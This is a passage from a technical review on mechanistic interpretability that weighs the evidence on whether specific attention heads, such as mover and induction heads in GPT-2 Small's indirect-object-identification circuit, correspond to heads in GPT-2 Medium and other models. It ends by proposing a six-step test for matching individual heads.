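3. They score each head by its share of those directions, multiplied by how consistently the layer's gradients point the same way.

The gradients cover only the weights that determine what a head writes, not those that determine where it attends. The output is a ranking of all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, and the analyst chooses how many of the top heads to include in the "circuit".

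On the IOI task, all of the top ten heads were among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified, whereas ten heads chosen at random would include about two of them. EAP-IG did equally well. This is good evidence that both methods find heads that matter, but not that they find the same ones. Each top ten leaves out 16 of the 26, so the two lists could have no heads in common.

Selecting heads from the same scores by a different rule gives a different list. Zhang and colleagues compared 12 tasks and found seven heads specific to IOI: inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, mover heads 9.6 and 9.9, backup head 10.2, and 8.3, which is not in the published circuit. The list includes none of the circuit's induction heads. A rule that favors heads used in only one task tends to leave out heads with wider uses, even if the circuit needs them.

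Zhang and colleagues also ran the method on Pythia 160M and report that, over the 12 tasks, it matched or beat the EAP methods in both models. The comparison is between ways of ranking heads within each model, so it doesn't show that the top heads in GPT-2 Small have counterparts in Pythia. They also caution that how consistent the gradients are across wordings depends on the model, so the same settings may not work equally well in both.

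### How a cutoff can create a difference

Suppose that Small and Medium each have eight heads, A to H, which do the same eight jobs, and that we already know which head matches which. Suppose also that the heads have the same order of importance in both models. A researcher keeps the top 2% of heads in each model, which is 3 of Small's 144 and 8 of Medium's 384, and measures the overlap:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{heads on both lists}}{\text{heads on either list}} = \frac{3}{8} = 37.5\%$$

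The two circuits are identical, but a list of three heads and a list of eight can't overlap by more than this. The next table compares the 2% rule with two fixed list lengths and shows what happens if head D moves up to second place in Medium.

| Heads kept in each model | Overlap, same order | Overlap, D second in Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Top 2% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Top 3 | 100% | 50% |
| Top 8 | 100% | 100% |

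Keeping the same number of heads from each model removes the original problem, but a short list is sensitive to small changes in rank. It would also cover less of the circuit in a model that splits one job among several heads. Another option is to add heads until they reproduce a fixed share of each model's logit difference, such as 90%, and report how many are needed. Backup and negative heads would need separate tests, since neither adds much to the logit difference in an intact model.

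Repeating the search within each model gives a baseline for the overlap between models, whatever rule is used. For example, a 65% overlap between Small and Medium is close to the most anyone could expect if two searches of Small share only 70% of their heads, but it suggests a real difference between the models if those two searches share 98%.

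## Evidence from retrained models and other model families

OpenAI released one GPT-2 Small and one GPT-2 Medium. If Medium has eight mover heads and Small has three, comparing these two models alone can't show whether the difference comes from size or is the sort that appears whenever someone trains the same model twice.

Suppose that the number of mover heads varies between refits with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 2$ in both sizes. If a researcher averages over $n$ refits of each size, chance alone typically produces a gap of about

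$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

That is 2.8 heads with one model of each size and 0.9 with ten of each. A gap of three heads would therefore be weak evidence that the sizes differ if there were only one model of each, but strong evidence if there were ten.

Researchers have studied one model family at many sizes, retrained small models, and compared different families. But no published study seems to have retrained both GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium many times and traced their circuits.

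### Pythia from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters

Tigges and colleagues traced circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. The Pythia models share a design and training data, and each has 154 saved checkpoints. Pythia 160M and 410M have the same shapes as GPT-2 Small and Medium and are probably the best available substitutes for them.

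The models did four tasks:

- IOI.
- Greater-than: after "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", a model should prefer endings above 32.
- Gendered pronouns: after "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't", it should prefer "he" to "she".
- Subject-verb agreement: after "The keys on the cabinet", it should prefer "are" to "is".

At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues looked for a circuit as follows.

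1. They paired each prompt with an altered one that favors a different answer, for example by changing who gives the drink.
2. They used EAP-IG, the gradient method, to estimate each connection's effect on the result.
3. They kept the connections with the largest estimated effects and gave all the others their altered values.
4. They searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance, trying sizes up to 5% of all connections.

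The last step checks that the selected connections form a working circuit. But a circuit can pass this check without the heads responsible for the remaining 20%, so a head's absence from the circuit is weak evidence that the model doesn't use that head.

Each type of head appeared at a similar point in training in models of different sizes. Most models formed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, less than 1% of the way through training, and successor heads at about the same time. Mover heads formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, while the models were learning IOI or just before. Copy-suppression heads formed in the same period, but their speed of formation and their strength varied more. Trott found similarly consistent timing for previous-token heads. But larger models did not always learn sooner. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned IOI fastest, while those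 with 6.9 and 12 billion learned it at about the same pace as Pythia 160M.

The shared training data probably explains some of this agreement. GPT-2 Small and Medium also share a corpus, so the result is more relevant to them than a comparison between model families would be. It doesn't show which individual heads correspond, though, because Tigges and colleagues added up the scores of all the heads in a circuit.

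They also tested whether models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters use the same algorithm for IOI. They measured three steps: the effect of mover and copy-suppression heads on the output, of inhibition heads on the mover heads, and of induction and duplicate-token heads on the inhibition heads. For each step they calculated

$$\text{share explained} = \frac{\text{total absolute effect of heads with the expected role}}{\text{total absolute effect of all heads}}$$

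Heads with known roles accounted for more than 70% of the absolute effect in the first step and generally more than 50% in the others, and their share stayed fairly level once the circuit had formed. This is good but incomplete evidence that the broad algorithm recurs across sizes, since a share of 50% leaves half the effect to heads with no known role. And because the share is based on absolute effects, two models could score the same on the first step even if copy suppression helped one and hurt the other.

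The circuit in Pythia 160M does not use duplicate-token heads, while the circuits in larger Pythia models do. But GPT-2 Small has the same shape as Pythia 160M, and its circuit includes duplicate-token heads, so something other than size must be involved, such as the training data or chance.

Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of heads and MLPs in the circuit was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for IOI and for subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. Each correlation is based on at most six models. With six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the greater-than correlation is significant. Tigges and colleagues interpret the trend as more heads sharing the same roles, rather than heads becoming more specialized.

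### Heads that change roles during training

The roles of individual heads were much less stable than the algorithm. In Pythia 160M, head 4.6 became a mover head after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one after 30 billion. The main successor head, 5.9, stopped filling that role towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 began to. The model's performance hardly changed.

The best successor head in this model therefore changed from one at a relative depth of 0.45 to one at a relative depth of 1, with no change in size, data or random seed. Without checkpoints from GPT-2's training, we can't tell whether similar changes occurred there. If they did, which head in Medium best matches a given head in Small could depend on when OpenAI stopped training each model.

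Heads can keep their roles when the training data changes. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Yongzhong Xu followed a retrained model with GPT-2 Small's architecture as its training data changed from one collection of web text to another. The same five heads passed the induction test before and after. But the extra training covered only about half a billion tokens, compared with Pythia's 300 billion.

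Xu also trained an eight-layer, 51-million-parameter model six times, changing only the random seed. The training data was short stories, with some examples that required the model to recall a code word from earlier in the text. All six models learned to do this, but with different heads. In one, removing four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four others from that layer had no effect. In the other five, the heads Xu identified were all in the last three layers.

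Changing the seed thus moved the main heads for a task from a relative depth of 0 to above 0.7, a larger shift than any between the IOI circuits of Small and Medium. A tiny model on an artificial task may be an extreme case, but *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* also found that heads become less stable across retraining runs as models get deeper, especially in the middle layers.

### Training the Small and Medium architectures again

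Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) report the most direct retraining of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*. They trained one model of each architecture, with the same settings, on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 117 million tokens. They then gave each model a block of 500 common tokens in random order, repeated once.

A head counted as an induction head if its attention to the ten tokens on either side of the current token's earlier copy peaked at the token immediately after that copy, however weak the peak was.

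| | Small architecture | Medium architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 20 of 144 (14%) | 45 of 384 (12%) |
| Average induction score of those heads | 0.0024 | 0.0012 |
| Perplexity | 19.8 | 19.5 |

The share of heads is nearly the same in both sizes, so Medium has more than twice as many. Medium's highest-scoring heads are also closer to the input than Small's. In OpenAI's two models, the induction heads in the IOI circuits differ in the same way. The two separately trained pairs therefore agree on the direction of the difference, but this would happen half the time if size had no effect.

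The induction heads in these models are very weak. Before any training, four of Small's heads met the definition, with an average score of 0.0007. After training on Wikitext, the average was only about three times that score in Small and less than twice that score in Medium. When Mistry and colleagues trained the Small architecture on 10 billion tokens of web text instead, the average reached 0.05. GPT-2 was also trained on web text, so its induction heads are probably more like the ones in that model.

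The number of induction heads also depends on the training setup. Small had 6 induction heads when Mistry and colleagues removed its position vectors, 25 when they halved them, and 39 when they trained it on the larger web corpus. Because the number varies so much at one size, and the study has only one training run for Medium, it can't show that size caused any particular difference. The results do make it likely that Medium has more induction heads than Small if both are trained similarly.

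### Counting induction heads in other models

Xu's counts are much lower. Xu counts a head if its attention to the induction token is at least 50 times its average attention to the other tokens. The count for Pythia 160M comes from a narrower search of 30 heads that Xu had already singled out.

| Model | Parameters | Total heads | Induction heads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small architecture, retrained | 124 million | 144 | 3–6 | 2–4% |
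| Pythia 160M | 160 million | 144 | 2 | 1.4% |
| Pythia 410M | 410 million | 384 | 11 | 2.9% |
| Pythia 1B | 1 billion | 128 | 3 | 2.3% |
| OLMo 1B | 1 billion | 256 | 3 | 1.2% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 7 billion, 1 billion active | 256 | 4 | 1.6% |

Xu concludes that a small circuit of 3 to 11 heads carries out induction in models of widely varying sizes, and that it doesn't grow in proportion to the total number of heads. The number of induction heads clearly doesn't track parameter count. Its relation to total heads is less clear, because Pythia 1B has fewer heads than GPT-2 Small, and the model with the most heads also has the most induction heads. Since GPT-2 Small and Medium differ greatly in total heads, the comparison between Pythia 160M and 410M is more relevant to them than the overall range.

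That comparison does suggest that the larger model spreads induction over more heads. Removing two heads from Pythia 160M cut its accuracy on Xu's induction test from 4.7% to 0.05%. Removing three from Pythia 410M cut its accuracy from 3.7% to 0.85%, and accuracy reached zero only when all 11 were removed. But both models started with low accuracy, getting only 94 and 74 of the 2,000 test sequences right.

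The counts also depend heavily on the cutoff. Pythia 1B has 3 induction heads at a cutoff of 50, 6 at 30 and 11 at 10, which spans the whole range that Xu reports across models. The counts differ even more between papers. Mistry and colleagues counted 39 induction heads and Xu counted 3 to 6, although both used models with GPT-2 Small's architecture, built with Karpathy's code and trained on samples of the same web corpus. Most of that difference probably comes from how each paper defines an induction head, so a count for Small from one paper should never be compared with a count for Medium from another.

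### Comparing numbers in different families

*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models use the same circuit to compare numbers. Four were from the Qwen family, and the others were Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B. The models answered questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" and were right at least 98% of the time.

To find the important heads, the researchers swapped the two numbers in a question, which changed the answer from yes to no, then restored one head's original output. A head scores 1 if this fully restored the original answer.

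| Model | Strongest head | Relative depth | Score | Runner-up's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.1 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 24.5 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 4B | 22.5 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.15 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.4 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25.8 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

In the Qwen models, the strongest heads are at similar relative depths. Bhardia and colleagues also plotted the residual stream along the two directions in which it varied most. In all four Qwen models, the yes questions and the no questions overlapped just before the strongest head's layer and separated just after it, which is consistent with the head computing the answer. In Llama, the two groups were already separate two layers before the strongest head, and in Gemma they began to separate about seven layers before it.

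This supports a shared design within Qwen and a different one elsewhere, but the contrast is less clear than it seems. Bhardia and colleagues say that no head stands out sharply in Llama, yet the gap between the strongest and second-strongest heads is larger in Llama than in Qwen2.5 7B. The plots also show only two directions and can miss a signal that lies along others, so overlap in them doesn't prove that the answer was absent.

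Even the Qwen circuits don't match head for head. The researchers identify two main heads in each of the two smaller models and only one in each of the others. In the smaller models, both main heads depend on a single earlier head. The equivalent links in Qwen3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B are much weaker. However, the results for Qwen3 4B list head 22.6 instead of 22.5, so the researchers may have tested the wrong head in that model.

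In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu found similar differences between model families on the greater-than task. Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE all gave a valid year 99.6% of the time. In each model, Xu removed the five heads that attended most selectively from the end of the prompt to the last two digits of the starting year. Accuracy fell by 69 percentage points in Pythia, 5 in OLMoE and 1 in OLMo, although OLMo's preference for valid years weakened considerably. OLMo and OLMoE have similar training data, so the same task and similar data don't guarantee that models depend on the same kind of head.

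Both studies show that the same behavior can have different causes inside different models. But like Xu's IOI results, they are weaker evidence about two models from the same family, such as GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium.

### Attention design and size

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that the design of a model's attention heads affects its circuits more than its size does. In Pythia, as in GPT-2, every head has its own keys and values, while in Qwen2.5 groups of six or seven heads share them. Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to do 80% of the possible damage to performance on a task. The table gives the counts from the smallest model to the largest.

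| Task | Pythia 160M, 1.4B, 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Induction | over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Recalling facts that all three models know | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

Shared keys and values may not be the cause of the striking contrast between families. The families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, as Venkatesh acknowledges. If removing one head in Qwen2.5 also disables the keys and values it shares, a count of one could mean that six or seven heads stopped working. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important head for both IOI and facts is in the first layer. Removing it might damage the model's processing of any text, in which case the removal wouldn't identify a circuit for either task. Venkatesh's control can't rule this out because it removed a random head from the middle layers.

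The figures for Pythia 160M also look doubtful. Causing 80% of the damage to factual recall supposedly required removing 135 of its 144 heads. Its normal logit difference on IOI was only 0.29, compared with the 3.79 that Dahiya and Blondin measured on their own sentences. Venkatesh concludes that this model has no working induction circuit, but Xu found two heads on which nearly all of its induction depended. Venkatesh's data also include a head that gives 67% of its attention to the position an induction head would attend to. So Pythia 160M probably does have induction heads, even if it performed badly on Venkatesh's test.

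All the GPT-2 models give each head its own keys and values, so this design choice can't explain any difference between Small and Medium. The Pythia figures are more relevant, and they show no simple effect of size. The number of heads needed for induction rises slightly from 1.4B to 6.9B, while the number needed for IOI falls and then rises.

### What to expect of Small and Medium

Because GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium belong to one family, the results within Pythia are the best guide to how they compare. The differences between families are more like an upper limit on how much two models that do the same task might differ. On that basis, the same types of head are likely to appear in both models, but most matches between individual heads will be partial.

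| Head type | In both models? | Likely relation between individual heads |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Almost certainly | One strong head in each may match, at a depth that is hard to predict |
| Duplicate-token | Yes, but one model may rely on them less | Uncertain |
| Induction | Almost certainly | More heads in Medium, which share the work |
| Inhibition | Very likely | A few heads in each, easier to match as groups |
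| Mover | Very likely | One head in Small may correspond to several in Medium |
| Copy suppression | Very likely | A similar mechanism, with effects that may differ in sign |
| Successor | Likely | The best head in each may match for ordered series, at any depth |

Previous-token heads are the best candidates for a one-to-one match. In the retrained GPT-2 Small, Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M, Xu found one head in each that attended to the previous token far more selectively than any other. These were heads 6.9, 3.2 and 5.2, at relative depths of 0.55, 0.27 and 0.22. The first two models have the same shape, yet their heads are further apart in depth than those of the two Pythia models. A search for the counterpart of Small's head 4.11 should therefore cover most of Medium's layers.

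A one-to-one match is much less likely for mover and induction heads, because larger Pythia models tend to use more heads for the same job, as OpenAI's GPT-2 Medium seems to do with its mover heads. Successor heads are also hard to predict. Gould and colleagues found none in GPT-2 Large by their definition, and another head replaced the best one in Pythia 160M late in training. These studies don't give a useful estimate for backup heads, because none of them removed the main heads and then looked for others that took over.

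## Why correspondences are asserted with little testing, and what a tested claim would include

No published work on the IOI task seems to match a specific mover head in GPT-2 Small with one in GPT-2 Medium. Most claims are about types of head or the circuit as a whole, and some are much better supported than others.

### How firmly researchers have worded their claims

Wang and colleagues claim the least. They discuss GPT-2 Medium in one short paragraph of their discussion section, where they call the analysis "preliminary", name no heads, and leave further analysis to future work.

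McDougall and colleagues cover GPT-2 Medium in an appendix, with two sentences and two charts. In their conclusion, they list the transfer of their results to other models as a limitation. They write that some of their findings carry over, but "we don't have a mechanistic understanding of copy suppression in these cases".

Merullo and colleagues did much more work on Medium and word their claim more firmly. They report in their abstract that the IOI circuit "reproduces on a larger GPT2 model", and add in the main text that all of its components are active there. They never traced the previous-token or backup heads, so their evidence doesn't support "all". They call their analysis of Large and XL "preliminary" and suggest only that the circuits may be functionally similar.

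Elhelo and Geva later built on these results by treating the mover heads of both models as known and checking whether their own method finds them. This is reasonable, but if a published label is wrong, a correct method will look worse for disagreeing with it.

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, cite "growing empirical evidence" that mechanisms are often at least partly shared. This evidence includes Merullo and colleagues' finding that two tasks share parts of a circuit, and Tigges and colleagues' finding that algorithms persist across model sizes. They also note that the field has no unified theory of when findings generalize.

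None of these later papers claims that head 9.9 has a specific counterpart in Medium. Readers who conclude that it does are going beyond the papers.

### Why the testing stops early

The researchers give some of the reasons themselves. The others are inferences from what they set out to do.

One likely reason is that the studies had aims other than matching heads. Wang and colleagues wanted to explain one behavior in one model, and McDougall and colleagues wanted to explain one head. Merullo and colleagues reproduced the IOI circuit in Medium only as a first step towards comparing two tasks. Pairing individual heads would not have helped any of them much. Time was also short, and even for Small, Wang and colleagues left out some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads "due to time constraints".

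Shared labels probably also lead people to assert correspondences without testing them. Small's 9.9 and Medium's 16.15 are both called mover heads, which makes it easy to treat them as the same head in two models. But Small has three mover heads and Medium has at least eight, so the label fits at least 24 possible pairs equally well.

The number of possible pairs is another obstacle. Comparing attention patterns for all 55,296 pairs of heads takes little compute, since one run of each model on a sentence gives every pattern, but it is hard to know which matches to believe. Even if a rule let through only one in a thousand unrelated pairs, about 55 would pass. Tracing connections also gets harder as models grow. Counting keys, queries and values separately, Small has 28,512 possible links between heads and Medium has 211,968.

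Researchers also have no agreed way to measure how similar two circuits are. Merullo and colleagues say in an appendix that they don't attempt a full answer, and that the criteria for including a component in a circuit are "not very well defined". They use the proportion of shared heads, which works for comparing the circuits for two tasks in the same model. Using it to compare Small with Medium would require first deciding which heads count as the same, which is the question at issue.

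Finally, the most thorough test of a circuit is expensive. Wang and colleagues ask whether a circuit $C$ and the full model $M$ still behave alike after losing the same set of heads $K$:

$$\text{incompleteness} = \big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

Here $F$ is the average logit difference. Suppose a model has two identical groups of heads, each of which can do the task alone. A circuit that contains only one group would perform as well as the model. But if a researcher removed that group from both the circuit and the model, the circuit would fail, while the model would still do the task with the other group.

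The 26 heads in GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets, and the 29 in GPT-2 Medium's have about 537 million. Wang and colleagues therefore tested only a sample of subsets. Tigges and colleagues did not use this test, which they describe as "seldom used due to its complexity and computational cost".

A replication that checked only performance could overlook two of the seven roles, the backup and negative heads. Wang and colleagues tested a reduced circuit that had half the heads of their complete circuit and left out both of these roles. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the complete circuit's was within 0.46.

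### The expectation that networks converge

The universality hypothesis also leads many researchers to expect matches. Trott quotes a 2020 essay in which Chris Olah and colleagues imagine that, if the strongest form were true, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" found in many models. If it were mostly false, they would have to study a few important models one at a time. A match between Small and Medium would therefore be welcome as well as expected. This may make researchers less inclined to look for evidence against it, though that is an inference and hard to test.

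It is still unclear how far the hypothesis holds. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali et al.) states that circuits are "rarely acid-tested" on retrained copies of the same architecture, and that nobody has systematically measured how similar the learned components are.

Elhelo and Geva report some evidence that heads correspond across models. For several relations, the best heads in different models reach similar scores. For mapping a country to its capital, the best head scores 0.98 in GPT-2 XL, 0.97 in Pythia 12B and 0.87 in Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.49 in Llama 3.1 8B. Similar scores show only that each model has at least one head that performs the mapping well.

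Universality can make it likely that Medium has mover heads without making any particular pair likely. Suppose that exactly one of eight mover heads in Medium is the true counterpart of 9.9. Before any test, the odds for 16.15 are 1 to 7. Bayes' rule gives the odds after a test:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{counterpart})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{another mover head})}$$

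Every mover head copies names, so passing a name-copying test leaves the odds at about 1 to 7. If the true counterpart would pass a more specific test 90% of the time and the other mover heads only 10%, passing it would raise the odds to 9 to 7, or a probability of 56%. Passing a second, independent test of the same quality would raise the probability to 92%. The true probabilities could be lower, since 9.9 may have no single counterpart.

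### When a brief check is enough

Much of the published work is easier to defend if we read it as making claims about types. To show that Medium has mover heads, researchers need to find only a few heads that attend to the right name, raise its score and affect the answer. They don't have to rule out the other candidates. A claim about types can also be useful. In Merullo and colleagues' intervention on a second task, such a claim correctly predicted how Medium's mover heads would respond.

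Wang and colleagues compare their work to the use of model organisms in biology, where a detailed study of one species often leads to discoveries about others. For this purpose, a short look at a second model is worth publishing because it helps other researchers decide where to look and can reveal problems early. Their paragraph on GPT-2 Medium did both, since they reported that some of the heads acting on the output attended to neither name. A brief replication does little harm if researchers label it as one, as Wang and colleagues mostly did.

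Matching heads may also be unnecessary if automated methods can trace a circuit in any new model, because someone who wants to change Medium's behavior could then search Medium directly. Trott considers this objection and replies that researchers would still need a theory to describe how the resulting circuits resemble each other. That seems right for anyone who wants to understand language models in general, but the objection is fairly strong for someone who only wants to edit Medium.

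### A mapping tested with controls

Shao and colleagues give a good example of how to test a correspondence between two models of different sizes. They wanted to predict which components (attention heads and MLPs) matter for a task in a larger model from those that matter in a smaller one. Their main experiment used versions of Llama 3 with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, which have 528 and 700 components.

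1. They estimated how important each component of the small model is for a task, which gave a list of 528 scores, $s$.
2. They multiplied the list by a matrix $W$ to get 700 predicted scores for the large model, $\hat{s} = sW$.
3. They converted each predicted score into a number $m_j$ between 0 and 1, then ran the large model on an altered prompt with each component's activation set to a mixture:

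$$\tilde{A}_j = m_j A_j^{\text{normal}} + (1-m_j)\,A_j^{\text{altered}}$$

4. They adjusted $W$ until the large model's output was close to its output on the normal prompt, with a penalty for restoring too many components.

Fitting one task would mean little, because for any single list $s$ that is not all zeros, some matrix $W$ turns it into any chosen list of 700 scores. Shao and colleagues therefore also trained $W$ on five tasks and tested it on a sixth. To check whether the small model's scores mattered, they repeated the test with those scores scrambled.

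The table shows the large model's performance with only the components with the highest predicted scores kept, averaged over different numbers of components. A random matrix scores 0.25 on every task.

| Task | $W$ trained on the other tasks | Scrambled scores | Direct search of the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Addition | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
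| Subtraction | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Science questions, easier set | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Science questions, harder set | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

The mapping clearly carries information about arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, but for IOI it is barely better than the scrambled version. Shao and colleagues also tried a mapping based only on depth, which did no better than a random matrix on any task. This is another reason not to rely on relative depth. The results were weaker when the models differed more in size, and much weaker for Qwen 2.5 models.

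This is still a claim about groups of components. Each predicted score can depend on all 528 scores from the small model, so $W$ doesn't pair individual heads. A head's importance also doesn't show what the head does. But comparisons of GPT-2 Small and Medium would be far more convincing with similar controls.

### Six steps for testing a match

A test of two individual heads could go from cheap comparisons to expensive ones.

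1. State the claim. It should say whether the two heads share a type or are each other's closest counterparts, and on what kind of text. If every mover head in Medium would satisfy the claim, it is about a type, and the remaining steps should test it as one.

2. Compare attention on varied inputs. Run both models on IOI sentences from several templates, with the names in both orders, and on ordinary text. Compare the match with a chance baseline, and with the scores of the other mover heads. It counts against the pair if the score is no better than chance, or if another head in either model matches about as well.

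3. Compare what the heads write. Both should raise the scores of the names they attend to, but they should also have similar profiles on other relations, such as country to capital. Opposite effects on the attended name would rule out the match. A better profile match elsewhere would count against it.

4. Intervene on both heads. Ablate each one alone, then again after removing a set $S$ of the other mover heads in its model. In the notation used for completeness, a head's share of the logit difference in the two cases is

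$$e(h) = \frac{F(M) - F(M \setminus \{h\})}{F(M)}, \qquad e(h \mid S) = \frac{F(M \setminus S) - F(M \setminus (S \cup \{h\}))}{F(M)}$$

The shares need not be equal, because Medium has more mover heads. If one head's share rises from 0.05 to 0.20 and the other's from 0.03 to 0.12, the two respond alike, since both shares quadruple. If one head's share instead rises from 0 to 0.20, that head looks more like a backup head. If removing one head helped the model and removing the other hurt it, that would also count against the match.

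5. Check the connections. Inhibition heads should steer both heads, preferably through the same mix of position and token signals, and both should affect the same types of later head. The inhibition heads must come from a separate search. If researchers identify them by their effect on a group of mover heads, finding that they affect that group proves nothing new. They could leave one mover head out of the search, then test the inhibition heads on it.

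6. Predict behavior on new inputs. Use what is known about the head in Small to predict what the head in Medium will do, and write the prediction down before running Medium. It counts against the match if the prediction fails. If it would have succeeded for any mover head, it supports only the type.

A suitable new input for the last step comes from Wang and colleagues, who added a sentence repeating the right name to IOI prompts. For example, a prompt might mention that Mary had a good day before John hands over the milk. Small then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time.

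If Medium's head 16.15 is the counterpart of Small's 9.9, its attention to "Mary" should drop most in the same sentences where 9.9's does, and 9.9 should agree more closely with 16.15 than with Medium's other mover heads. Few researchers have run such tests, even within one model. Nainani and colleagues describe earlier comparisons of circuits across prompt formats as mostly qualitative.

A pair of heads that fails a step may still play the same role. Two heads can do the same job with different attention patterns, so a poor result in step 2 is less serious than one in step 4 or 5. A pair that passes only steps 2 and 3 would be a good candidate, but the match would not yet be established.

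### Head 9.9 in Small and head 16.15 in Medium

No published work pairs Medium's head 16.15 with Small's head 9.9. Head 16.15 is a convenient example because Merullo and colleagues consistently list it as a mover head and rank it among the three most important for IOI. The claim to test is that 16.15 matches 9.9 more closely than any other head in Medium does on IOI sentences. The table shows the published evidence for the other five steps.

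| Step | Head 9.9 | Head 16.15 | Have researchers compared the two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Attention | Attends to the right name | Attends to the right name | No |
| 3. Output | Copies names | Copies names | Both pass the same name-copying test |
| 4. Intervention | Patching it lowers the logit difference, and backups are known | Patching it lowers the logit difference, but nobody has traced its backups | No |
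| 5. Connections | Inhibition heads steer it, and it affects the negative heads | Inhibition heads steer a group of five that includes it, with no known effect on negative head 19.1 | No, but there may be a difference |
| 6. New inputs | Tested on sentences with extra names | Raises the right color more after the intervention on Colored Objects | No |

This evidence supports the claim that both are mover heads, but very little of it favors 16.15 over Medium's other mover heads. For example, heads 15.14 and 17.4 also copy names, and both were in the group that Merullo and colleagues used to find the inhibition heads. The result on Colored Objects followed from a prediction about mover heads in general.

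The possible difference in step 5 is weak evidence against the match. Merullo and colleagues could have missed the mover heads when they searched for the heads that steer 19.1, and 19.1 may not be the counterpart of Small's negative heads.

Behaviors peculiar to individual heads would probably distinguish the candidates better. When Merullo and colleagues traced how Medium names a country's capital, the mover heads that mattered most included 16.2, 19.15, 20.6 and 20.12, but not 16.15. Head 19.15 also tends to copy the word "brown" even when it is the wrong answer. If 9.9 strongly raises the score for "Paris" when it attends to "France", then 16.2 or 19.15 may be a better match than 16.15.

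Checking this would require little more than a list of countries and the weights of both models. Running the two models on a few hundred varied sentences would complete step 2. It would make sense to do both checks on all of Medium's mover heads first, then intervene only on the two or three that remain.
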